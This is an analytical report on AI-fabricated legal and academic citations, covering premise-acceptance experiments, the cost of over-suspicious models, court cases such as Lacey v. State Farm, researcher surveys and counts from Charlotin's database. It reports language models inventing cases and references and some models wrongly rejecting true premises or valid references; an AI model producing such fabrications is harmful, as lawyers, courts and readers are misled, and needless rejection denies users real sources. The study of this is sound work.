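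With the useless premise, the model replied that it could not calculate the total because the problem gave no prices, but with the invented price, it multiplied and answered $42. Across four open models, the usable premise made the model 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to reply that the question had no answer and 9 to 37 points more likely to give an answer. The drop in such replies was smaller in larger models, but it occurred in all four.

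The smallest model was also less likely to point out that a fact was missing when the user asserted it instead of asking for it. Given passages that lacked a certain fact, the model pointed out the gap 94.7% of the time when the question asked for the fact, but only 52.7% of the time when the question included an invented value. Two other models pointed out nearly every gap in both conditions, so this result rests on one model, though all three models in a similar test with mathematics problems showed a drop.

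The details people remember about a source, such as the judge, court or year, usually fit into a citation. A wrong judge's name may therefore attract less suspicion than an irrelevant remark, such as where the user read the case. A famous judge's name might also weaken the internal signal that leads a model to decline.

However, Madiraju points out that accepting a premise can be cooperative. In ordinary conversation, someone who says "given that they cost $3" is often entitled to set the terms, and nobody had told the models to reject information that appeared only in the question. The problems neither supported nor contradicted the invented premises. So the experiment shows when models check a premise without being asked, not whether they can check one on request.

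A request for a citation is different because a user can't stipulate that a court decision exists the way they can stipulate a price, and someone who wants a case for a brief isn't asking what such a case might have said. Accepting the premise is cooperative only in a narrow sense, because it gives the user the words they asked for but not the source they need. These tests involved no citations, so they offer a plausible explanation of how a wrong detail gets through but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

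### The cost of suspicion

The obvious remedy is to make models less likely to accept what users tell them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several ways of doing this on four sets of questions, some with false presuppositions and some without. In some methods, the model first looked for false presuppositions, or extracted each presupposition and checked it. The simplest alternative was just to ask the question.

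Methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions almost always did worse on questions without them. Their weak point was checking whether a presupposition was true. Gemini 3 Flash with web search tended to reject whatever it could not confirm. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler factual questions, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones.

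How much this matters depends on how often users are wrong. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and judged that about 13 contained a false presupposition. When they weighted the scores by that share, just asking the question scored best overall. With these weights, a method that loses one point on questions without a false presupposition has to gain 6.7 points on questions with one to break even (0.87 divided by 0.13).

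This calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in legal research they are not. If a model wrongly doubts a real case, the lawyer can check it in a database in a few minutes, but an invented case may end up in a court filing. Suppose a suspicious method gains as many points on false presuppositions as it loses on sound questions. A lawyer should still prefer it if missing a false presupposition is at least seven times as harmful as raising a needless objection. The balance could be different for a person without access to a legal database, who may have to give up a real case because the model doubted it.

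Telling a model to be careful can also make it perform worse. Madiraju instructed one small model to decide whether to answer, ask for more information or reject the question before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of self-contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This test covered only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't rule out that better instructions would help.

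For citations, the same trade-off would mean that a model more often calls real but obscure sources nonexistent. An evaluation that contains only invented cases would not detect these errors and would rank a model like Llama 2 near the top.

### From an effect to a share of cases

Even a precise measurement of the effect would not show how many fabricated citations partial recall causes, because that also depends on how common partial recall is. Let *p* be the share of requests that include a partial detail, and *R* the relative risk. If the fabrication rate without a detail is *f*, the rate across all requests is *f*(1 − *p*) + *fRp*, which equals *f*(1 + *p*(*R* − 1)). Take the details away and it would be *f*. The share of fabrications due to the details is therefore:

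*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all requests contain a partial detail and that the detail makes fabrication 1.5 times as likely. The formula then attributes 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of fabrications to the details. If the fabrication rate without a detail is 20%, then in 1,000 requests, the 500 without a detail produce 100 fabrications and the 500 with one produce 150. There would have been 200 fabrications without any details, so the details account for 50 of the 250.

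In this example, 60% of the fabrications (150 of 250) come from requests that contain a partial detail, although the details cause only 20%. Someone who collected the chat histories behind fabricated citations could find a partial detail in most of them and greatly overestimate its effect.

The next table uses other illustrative values, 0.13 (the share of chat questions with a false presupposition) and 2.2 (the largest ratio from the test with publication years). Neither is an estimate for partial recall.

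| Relative risk | Share due to details if *p* = 0.13 | Share due to details if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −3% | −11% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 20% |
| 2.2 | 13% | 38% |

A negative share means that the details prevent fabrications. At −11%, there would be 11% more fabrications if users left them out.

Correct, partly wrong and false details probably have different effects, so the calculation should add up *p*(*R* − 1) for each and use the total in the formula. If 30% of requests contain a correct detail with a relative risk of 0.8, 15% a partly wrong one with a risk of 1.5, and 5% a false one with a risk of 3, the total is −0.06 + 0.075 + 0.10, or 0.115, and the share is about 10%. In this example, false details add the most harm although they are the rarest, and correct details offset more than a third of the harm from the other two.

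The relative risk, *R*, also has a ceiling, because no rate can exceed 100%. The five newest models that Topaz and colleagues tested fabricated a reference in 35.3% of responses when the prompt included no remembered detail, so *R* for such models could not be above about 2.8. The less often a model fabricates references on ordinary requests, the larger the relative increase a false detail can cause.

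Nobody has measured *R* for any of the three kinds of detail, and *p* is also unknown. The 13% from general chat is a poor substitute for *p* because it covers only false premises and comes from 100 questions, which gives a range of roughly 8% to 21%. Few of those questions are likely to have asked for a source. Wang and colleagues themselves expect false premises to be more common in fields such as law and medicine, where users often lack background knowledge.

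People who represent themselves in court may well supply more false premises than lawyers do. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, note that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented party. They argue that legal tests of language models use questions already prepared by experts, with the relevant facts in order and no popular misconceptions about the law. They think models probably build on these users' mistaken premises, but the tests they review could not have detected this.

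Chat histories could provide *p* if they included requests that ended well, but they could not provide *R* on their own. People tend to half remember well-known sources, which models also cite most accurately. Requests with a remembered detail might therefore show less fabrication than others even if the detail itself made no difference.

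## Why the person using the model did not check

An invented reference does no harm until somebody passes it on, and that person could usually have found out within minutes that the source did not exist. In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected lawyers' own accounts of why they had not checked. The reporters searched researcher Damien Charlotin's database of more than 410 cases of AI errors in court and pulled records in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants, but they also mentioned illness, bereavement, malware and a failed internet connection.

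### Taking the model for a search engine

Schwartz thought in 2023 that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, and some lawyers were still making that mistake two years later. One in New York told the court he had no idea such tools could invent cases. Another, whom a California appeals court fined $10,000, said he had not checked the quotations in his briefs because he had not known that AI often makes up legal sources.

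A database returns nothing when it holds no matching case, so a lawyer who gets a result knows that the case exists and only has to decide whether it helps. A language model may return a case even when no matching case exists. A lawyer who has used databases for years can easily skip checking that the case is real, because database results never needed that check.

AI features inside legal databases blur the difference between searching a database and using a chatbot. One Washington lawyer had used Westlaw for twenty years before trying the AI product of its rival Lexis "as a natural language search engine". The lawyer had never had a problem with the product and ignored its warning to double-check citations. A good record can mislead even a careful person. Suppose 5% of a tool's references are false, and the errors occur independently. A user who checks the first ten has a 60% chance of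 finding nothing wrong. If the user then stops checking, a brief with 20 more of the tool's citations has a 64% chance of including at least one that is false.

Ignorance is a weaker explanation now than it was in 2023. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, is surprised that lawyers still submit fabricated citations. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that such filings continue despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

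### Asking a model whether the citation is real

Some people do check, but they rely on another AI answer, as Schwartz eventually did with *Varghese*. A Louisiana lawyer told the court that she had "mistakenly verified" her citations with Westlaw Precision, which she described as an AI-assisted research tool, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. She could not produce the research history, so her account of what the product did is hard to test.

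*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could check references. Each model was asked separately about 100 references from published computer science papers, half of them valid and half invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, accepting about 30% of the valid references and 54% of the invalid ones. At those rates, a reference with a 50% chance of being valid has only about a 36% chance once a model accepts it. The most accurate model, Baidu's ERNIE, was right 56% of the time, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references along with all the invalid ones.

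A score that far below chance is odd, because guessing at random should get about half right. The invalid references had all got past peer reviewers, and some of the errors in those papers were real titles with small changes, so the set may have been unusually misleading. The researchers also switched on web search through a third-party service, which they warn may not have activated each developer's full search tools. A model that looks a title up should do better. But the test doesn't support treating a model's answer about whether a reference is real as an adequate check.

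### A citation that says what the reader expects

A lawyer who asks a model for supporting cases already thinks the law is on the client's side, so a case that agrees gives no reason to doubt it. Some evidence of this comes from *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published the lawyers' sworn explanations along with the sanctions order. Their brief cited an invented case, *Booth v. Allstate*, for the rule that an insurer cannot use privilege (the right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential) to hide evidence of bad faith. Two of the lawyers swore that the case appeared not to exist, but that the rule was correct or that other courts had adopted it. Hancock likewise knew and agreed with the statements for which GPT-4o invented references.

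This evidence is only suggestive. The lawyers in *Lacey* had a reason to stress that the law was right, since that made the error look less harmful. Nearly everything a brief cites supports its argument, so a false citation will usually agree with the writer whether or not that agreement is why nobody caught it. To test whether agreement matters, a researcher would have to plant false citations both for and against what readers believe, and count how many of each they caught.

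### Deadlines

A South Carolina lawyer blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". Lawyers in Michigan said they had lost their internet connection while assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits due by midnight. A lawyer in Indiana said a three-day deadline had left no time to review a paralegal's draft carefully. The judge noted that the deadline was not arbitrary and that the dispute had come up at a conference almost three weeks before the other side filed its motion.

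Deadlines probably matter, because a court notices a late brief at once but may never notice that nobody checked the citations. But lawyers whose citations are accurate have deadlines too, and a collection of cases involving fabricated citations can't show whether the lawyers responsible had less time. Checking need not take long. After the special master in *Lacey* ordered a full review, the lawyers checked every citation in their brief within three days.

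### Assuming that a colleague had checked

In seven of the accounts 404 Media published, someone other than the lawyer answering to the court had drafted the document or supplied the false citations. These people included paralegals, clerks and hired brief writers. The lawyer who signed was often relying on that person's work and may not have known that AI was involved.

*Lacey* gives the most detailed record of how this happens. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was the special master, an official the court appoints to handle part of a case. He asked for a short brief on whether State Farm could withhold certain documents.

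Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial. He used CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool to help write an outline, which he emailed to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates on 9 April 2025 without saying he had used AI. Copeland had read the State Bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to check its output.

The associate who drafted the brief had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. He checked the cases he had found himself but believed those in the outline were "already cite checked". The K&L Gates partner read a draft, made general comments and "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that somebody would check the citations before filing. Ellis George took over the final version, and Copeland assumed the check had already happened.

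K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using specialised legal AI tools until they had received training. This safeguard made no difference because the AI material arrived in an email from another firm.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner wrote that the cited authorities had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him, so he looked some of them up. He could not find *Booth*, and a long quotation attributed to a real decision did not appear in it. He emailed the lawyers about those two problems on the afternoon of 14 April, and they treated his short list as a complete check of their brief. Two hours later they filed a version that dealt with those two citations but left about half a dozen other AI errors in place. The K&L Gates partner later swore he had been confident that those were the only problems.

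Wilner almost put the false material into a judicial order. He struck the plaintiff's briefs, denied her request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, but he did not penalize any individual lawyer.

Even a small random check would probably have exposed the problem if the checker had read the cases. If nine of 27 citations are wrong, including two to invented cases, reading three of the cited cases at random has a 72% chance of catching at least one error. Checking only whether those three cases exist has a 21% chance of catching an invented one.

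Having more lawyers on a brief may make a check less likely. Suppose a lawyer checks the citations 90% of the time when working alone, but only 40% of the time when colleagues may have done it. The chance that nobody checks is then 10% for the lone lawyer and about 22% (0.6 cubed) for a team of three who decide independently.

### Receiving the brief at the last minute

American lawyers who take a case outside their own area often work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court who may file papers that others wrote. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that all three lawyers behind a brief with AI-generated authorities had broken professional conduct rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but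 took responsibility for its errors.

The judge thus treated the failure to check as a breach even though local counsel had little time to do it. The brief's late delivery, his acceptance of responsibility, or both may have affected the penalty. The lawyers who sent the brief decided how much time he would have, so the late delivery reflects more on their conduct than on his.

In a case with a similar division of work, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances in which two lawyers had misquoted authorities or cited ones that were irrelevant or did not support the point. One of the lawyers, Goldin, had signed the motion and filed it with his own electronic credentials. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Kearney punished both. One had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, and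 the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group.

When a lawyer delegates the check, the correction can also contain errors. In a 2026 opinion from the Delaware Courts, the plaintiffs' lawyer had admitted to not verifying citations and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. The plaintiffs then filed a corrected brief that, as in *Lacey*, fixed only the most visible errors. It removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which the defendants' lawyer had to point out.

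### How far to believe the explanations

A lawyer's admission that nobody checked the citations is fairly safe to believe, because it hurts the lawyer and the nonexistent case in the filing supports it. The lawyer's stated reason for not checking is less reliable, since the lawyer hopes for a lighter penalty and is often the only witness to the events described.

Judges do not always accept lawyers' explanations for false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling about a lawyer named Castro, who insisted that a case he had cited existed. The judge found nothing under the citation Castro had given. Castro said he had meant a case that did exist under the same name, but it had a different number and came from a different Florida court nine years earlier. The judge called his response "as colossal a collection of excuses and projection" as the court had seen in 25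 years. In April 2026, another federal judge reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, for an AI-drafted brief and criticised his "lack of candor", according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* (2026).

A Texas lawyer blamed computer trouble, an absent assistant and a law clerk who had used AI without permission. He gave the court a $480 invoice for computer repairs, including work on a printer. The invoice makes the computer trouble believable, but it does not explain why he failed to check the citations. By his own account, he had read the clerk's draft without examining the cases.

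The accounts in *Lacey* are better evidence than most. Three lawyers described the same events under oath, the court received a copy of the outline, and Wilner had no reason to doubt them. But the accounts were not wholly independent. The two K&L Gates lawyers both called the errors "inadvertent" and the result of "honest miscommunication". Copeland also could not say which of his three tools had produced the false material, or whether he had miscopied some of it himself.

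### How researchers treat references

Researchers rarely have to explain a false reference to a judge, so the best evidence about their habits comes from surveys. Xu and colleagues recruited researchers through social media and by emailing 300 authors and programme committee members from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. They received 97 responses and dropped three as inconsistent. Of the 86 people who said whether they used AI tools for research, 75 did.

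| Who answered | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | Always look up an AI-supplied reference, even if it looks perfect | 65 of 75 (87%) |
| AI users | Have cited a paper suggested by AI without reading it in full | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| Everyone | Have pasted in a ready-made reference without checking it | 39 of 94 (41%) |
| Reviewers | Check a submission's reference list carefully | 7 of 30 (23%) |
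| Reviewers | Have ever suspected a submission of containing fake references | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Everyone | Think peer review is poor at catching errors in references | 70 of 94 (74%) |

The detailed answers are slightly less alarming than the headline figures. Of the 39 people who had pasted in an unchecked reference, 26 said they did so rarely. The 77% of reviewers who "do not thoroughly check" references include 18 who skim them and five who don't look at them at all. Most of the reviewers who look at references are looking for important work that the authors left out, and only about ten of the 30 said they checked whether the papers exist.

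When an AI tool supplies a broken link or DOI, 45 of the 75 AI users assume the paper exists and search for it, while 24 assume the model made it up and discard the reference. Four ask the AI for another link. Two keep the citation but delete the DOI, which removes a clue that might have alerted a reader.

The sample is small, and about a third of the respondents were undergraduate or master's students. With only 30 reviewers, the true share who check carefully could be anywhere from about 12% to 41%, and that range assumes a random sample, which this was not. People also tend to overstate their diligence, and Xu and colleagues suspect that happened here because 87% claim always to verify AI references, while 41% admit to pasting in references they had not checked. But both answers could be true if researchers distrust chatbots and trust the databases from which they usually copy references.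 Of the 84 people who named their main source for reference details, 61 gave Google Scholar's "Cite" button.

That trust can also spread errors. The error the team found most often in published papers was a wrong title for *AugMix*, a real 2020 paper on image recognition. It appeared in 16 papers at three conferences. The researchers traced it to the citation button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review.

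Xu and colleagues found the error in a larger audit. They used a program to search for the title of each of 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published at the eight conferences between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 references it flagged. Of these, 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid, including 603 that were untraceable. In all, 604 papers (1.07%) had at least one invalid reference. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The program compared only titles, so it would have missed references with real titles and invented co-authors.

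Authors and reviewers were missing untraceable references before ChatGPT existed. A 2022 security paper, for example, cited a conference article that was not in the proceedings. Language models therefore added to an existing weakness in human checking. The timing of the 2025 rise fits heavier AI use, but the audit can't show which references came from a model.

The team also asked its 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they produced, 50.3% were invalid, with rates ranging from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The prompt required an exact number of references and forbade apologies or an empty list, so the models had no permitted way to decline. In the survey, 31 of the 75 AI users said that at least a fifth of the references they got from chatbots did not exist, which suggests that users know about the problem.

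Xu and colleagues write in their discussion that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates than others. They surveyed participants about habits and opinions and did not examine anyone's citations, so their data can't support that claim.

### How much is over-trust in machines?

Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice too readily *automation bias*. They have studied it in settings such as aviation and medicine, where people may follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system gave no warning. A lawyer who cites a chatbot's invented case seems to do both. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that fluent, well-formatted text leads researchers to accept references without checking them.

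The claim that people don't check citations because they trust AI too much is an inference. The court records show that people did not check, and some researchers in the survey admitted to not checking. Neither source compares how the same people treat the same reference when it comes from a machine and when it comes from a person. Someone who never checks citations from any source would leave the same record as someone who trusts AI too much.

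Automation bias also can't explain much of what happened in *Lacey*. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that AI had helped write the outline, so they were trusting a senior colleague. Only Copeland was relying on a machine, and he thought others would check his work.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give practising lawyers a draft with a known number of false citations and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would be told that AI wrote the draft, another that a colleague wrote it, and the third that a colleague had already checked it. The share of false citations each group caught would show how much trust in machines adds to ordinary trust in colleagues. Researchers should also count how many genuine citations each group wrongly rejected.

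## How many fabricated citations reach courts, and who finds them

When the person filing a brief doesn't check its citations, the opposing side or the court has to catch the false ones. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the best-known database of the ones they catch in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

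### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party had relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but he includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. He tracks only false citations connected to AI. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because American court information is easier to get.

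Each entry is a decision, which may cover one false citation or many. *Mata* is a single entry with ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. A self-represented litigant in *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho* received two warnings six months apart, and the case appears twice. The earliest entry, from Brazil in April 2023, lists no false citation. A lawyer had filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and the country's electoral court imposed a fine.

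Charlotin's database records who used the AI, which tool they used, what kind of error resulted and how the court responded. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the database at the end of May 2026, 37 involved at least one invented case. Most of the others involved invented rules or evidence, false quotations or misdescribed cases. The outcome was a warning in 12 of the 50 and was left blank in 11, so the database total is not a count of sanctions.

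The AI tool is usually unknown. Charlotin named it in only six of those 50 decisions, marking it "Implied" in 39 and "Unidentified" in five. The database therefore can't show which tools are riskiest. It also doesn't record what the user typed, so it can't show how often partial recall was involved.

Charlotin has built a citation checker from the database and offers demonstrations of it, so he benefits somewhat if the problem looks large. But he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

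### Rapid growth and a possible fall

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases on 9 June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By late December it held about 712 decisions from around the world, and courts had written about 90% of them that year, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. A separate count of court opinions, Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), found a sevenfold increase in 2025.

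In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, written for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) took the US figures from the database on 27 July 2026. She broke down only the last two years by party.

| Year | US decisions | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | | | |
| 2024 | 37 | | | |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 | 4 |
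| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 405 | 256 | 4 |

The total grew quickly, but self-represented litigants' share of the US decisions hardly changed. It was 59% in 2025 and 61% in the first seven months of 2026.

Better detection alone might explain the increase in 2025. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a good argument against the idea that Charlotin had merely improved his searches, but it doesn't rule out more vigilant judges. A judge who started looking up citations in 2025 would have written new decisions that year without adding to the count for 2024.

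The count now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests systems for checking legal citations, found in June that hallucination rates on legal questions had not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. That is some reason to doubt that explanation.

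Delays in finding decisions may also explain part of the fall. The four quarterly figures total 1,390. If they count cases by decision date, the other 944 cases in the database were decided before 2026. The database held only about 712 cases in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 older ones since then, an increase of about a third. If late additions raised the third-quarter figure for 2026 by 23%, it would match the present first-quarter figure. The fourth-quarter figure is probably the least complete.

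### Why the count is not a rate

The number of decisions on the list is the product of five factors: how many documents people file, what share they write with AI, what share of those still contain invented material, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge then writes about it in a decision that Charlotin finds. If AI use triples and courts become twice as likely to notice, the count rises sixfold even if AI-assisted filings are as reliable as before, and it could rise even if they became more reliable.

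AI use has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, almost none of the complaints examined from 2022 showed signs that AI had helped to draft them, but by 2026 over a third did. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use was close to certain, and on a set of controls. Without calibration, a detector's result can mean very little, since one flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints depending on its settings.

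LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* estimates one documented hallucination for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. It acknowledges that this rate leaves out errors nobody caught and includes cases in which nobody used AI. The true rate among cases involving AI could therefore be much higher. Nobody knows the real figures, but if, for example, people had used AI in 10% of those cases and courts had documented one error in five, the rate would be 50 times higher, or about one in 820.

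Even the number of published decisions is uncertain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's US count in early June 2026 with the number of decisions on Lexis and Westlaw that carried a warning about invented authority.

| Source | US decisions | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
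| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

About two-thirds of Charlotin's US cases come from federal courts, although state courts handle most American litigation. This seems more likely to be because many state trial court rulings never reach any of these lists than because invented citations are more common in federal court.

Comparing the lists entry by entry would help estimate the total number of decisions. If two lists were independent samples of the same decisions, the total would be roughly the product of their sizes divided by the number of entries they share. If Charlotin and Lexis had 700 decisions in common, for example, the estimate would be about 1,340. But a prominent ruling is likely to appear on every list, which would make this estimate too low. It would also cover only decisions in which a court discussed fabricated citations.

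Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of British cases, which reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so his total can't be compared directly with Charlotin's.

### Are small firms more careless?

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used the database to find out which lawyers file these documents. She looked up the lawyers' firms in 114 US cases, decided between June 2023 and 7 October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total was 129, counting repeat appearances.

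| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyers responsible represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest, which included bankruptcy and family matters, didn't fit either category. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, accounted for 12 of the 114 cases, and one of them had four within 30 days. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone, but a few wrong guesses would not change the overall pattern.

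Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up most of the list even if every firm were equally careful. Determining whether small firms are more careless would require knowing their share of AI-assisted filings, which nobody has measured. Excluding government offices, 116 of the 127 firms (91%) had 25 lawyers or fewer. If such firms also produced 91% of AI-assisted filings, their error rate would match that of larger firms. If they produced 80%, their rate would be 2.6 times as high, and if they produced 95%, it would be about half as high.

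Working conditions at small firms may also make errors more likely. Pfefferkorn mentions busy caseloads and too little support, and some firms, like Schwartz's, have only limited access to a legal database. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the draft, though the extra lawyers in *Lacey* didn't prevent the errors there.

Plaintiffs' lawyers may also appear so often partly because they are more likely to be caught. A lawyer working alone for an injured customer often faces a company whose lawyers have full access to Westlaw and a client who pays them to look up every case. Larger firms may be better placed to find and withdraw an error before a judge writes about it, though they don't always do so. According to Charlotin, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in the country, apologised in April 2026 for invented and misquoted cases in a bankruptcy filing after opposing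 lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed them out.

Researchers could test these explanations by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings from firms of each size. Differences in how often firms get caught would then not affect the results. If the researchers also knew which filings involved AI, they could tell whether firms with more fabricated citations used AI more or checked citations less. Until someone does this, Pfefferkorn's figures are good evidence of who appears in the database but only weak evidence of who is careless.

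Self-represented litigants outnumbered lawyers in the data that Pfefferkorn downloaded, with 160 US cases, though she left them out of her analysis. They account for about 60% of the database, while only 27% of federal civil cases had at least one self-represented party in the figures Lou and Shin cite. The two percentages cover different courts and years, but a gap that large suggests that self-represented litigants submit more than their share of filings with fabricated citations. Many can't afford a legal database, and their opponents usually have lawyers who can check what they file.

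### Who notices

The database doesn't record who discovered each error, so there is no reliable breakdown. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes find them on their own.

Opponents have the strongest motive to look for fabricated citations, because showing that the other side's authorities don't exist quickly weakens its argument. Avianca's lawyers did this in *Mata*, and Citibank's did it in *Grimmer v. Citibank*, where the self-represented plaintiff then admitted to using an AI drafting tool. The work can be expensive. In one New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

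Lawyers sometimes keep citing fabricated cases after the other side points out the problem. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that in the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer cited many of the invented cases after learning that earlier ones were false. At oral argument, the lawyer's defence was that 90% of the citations were accurate.

Opponents also miss errors, or at least don't report them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeals court that, while preparing for oral argument, noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in a plaintiff's brief. The brief also misrepresented the law when it cited ten other cases. Judge Hector LaSalle asked the landowner's lawyer why the other side had not raised any of this, and made clear that he expected opposing lawyers to do so.

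That left the court to discover the invented authorities, as Law360 reports it did in the Delaware case in which the magistrate judge spared local counsel. Judges and their law clerks mostly check by hand, and *Who Checks the Citations?* points out that this takes longest when the case doesn't exist. A real case turns up on the first search, but someone who finds nothing has to try other spellings, courts and databases before concluding that the case doesn't exist. Decisions tend to credit "the court" with the discovery, so they rarely show whether a clerk or the judge made it.

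In January 2026, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff in *Mendez v. City of Topeka* without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software, which identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

Opponents and courts together catch more fabricated citations than either would alone, but they still miss some. If opponents caught 60% and courts independently caught 40% of the rest, 24% would go undetected. The share would be higher if both tended to miss the same ones, such as a citation for a point nobody disputes.

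### When the usual checkers fail

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides submitted invented citations, according to *AI Hallucinations in Court*, a guide from the legal software company Clio. One party's out-of-state lawyers prepared a filing that contained them, and their local counsel in Mississippi signed off on it. The other party's out-of-state lawyers responded with invented citations of their own, and their local counsel signed off on those too.

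The court found the false citations in both sides' filings when it reviewed them. In June 2026 the judge removed every lawyer from the case but allowed it to continue. Opposing lawyers can catch false citations only if they look them up, and a lawyer who hasn't looked up the cases in their own brief is unlikely to have looked up the other side's. The signatures of two local lawyers did not prevent the false citations either.

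No opposing party checks a judge's own order before it comes out. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. Bloomberg Law reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized both judges over the rulings. In letters that Grassley released that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' normal review. That left lawyers to catch the errors, which is awkward for anyone who has to appear before the same judge again.

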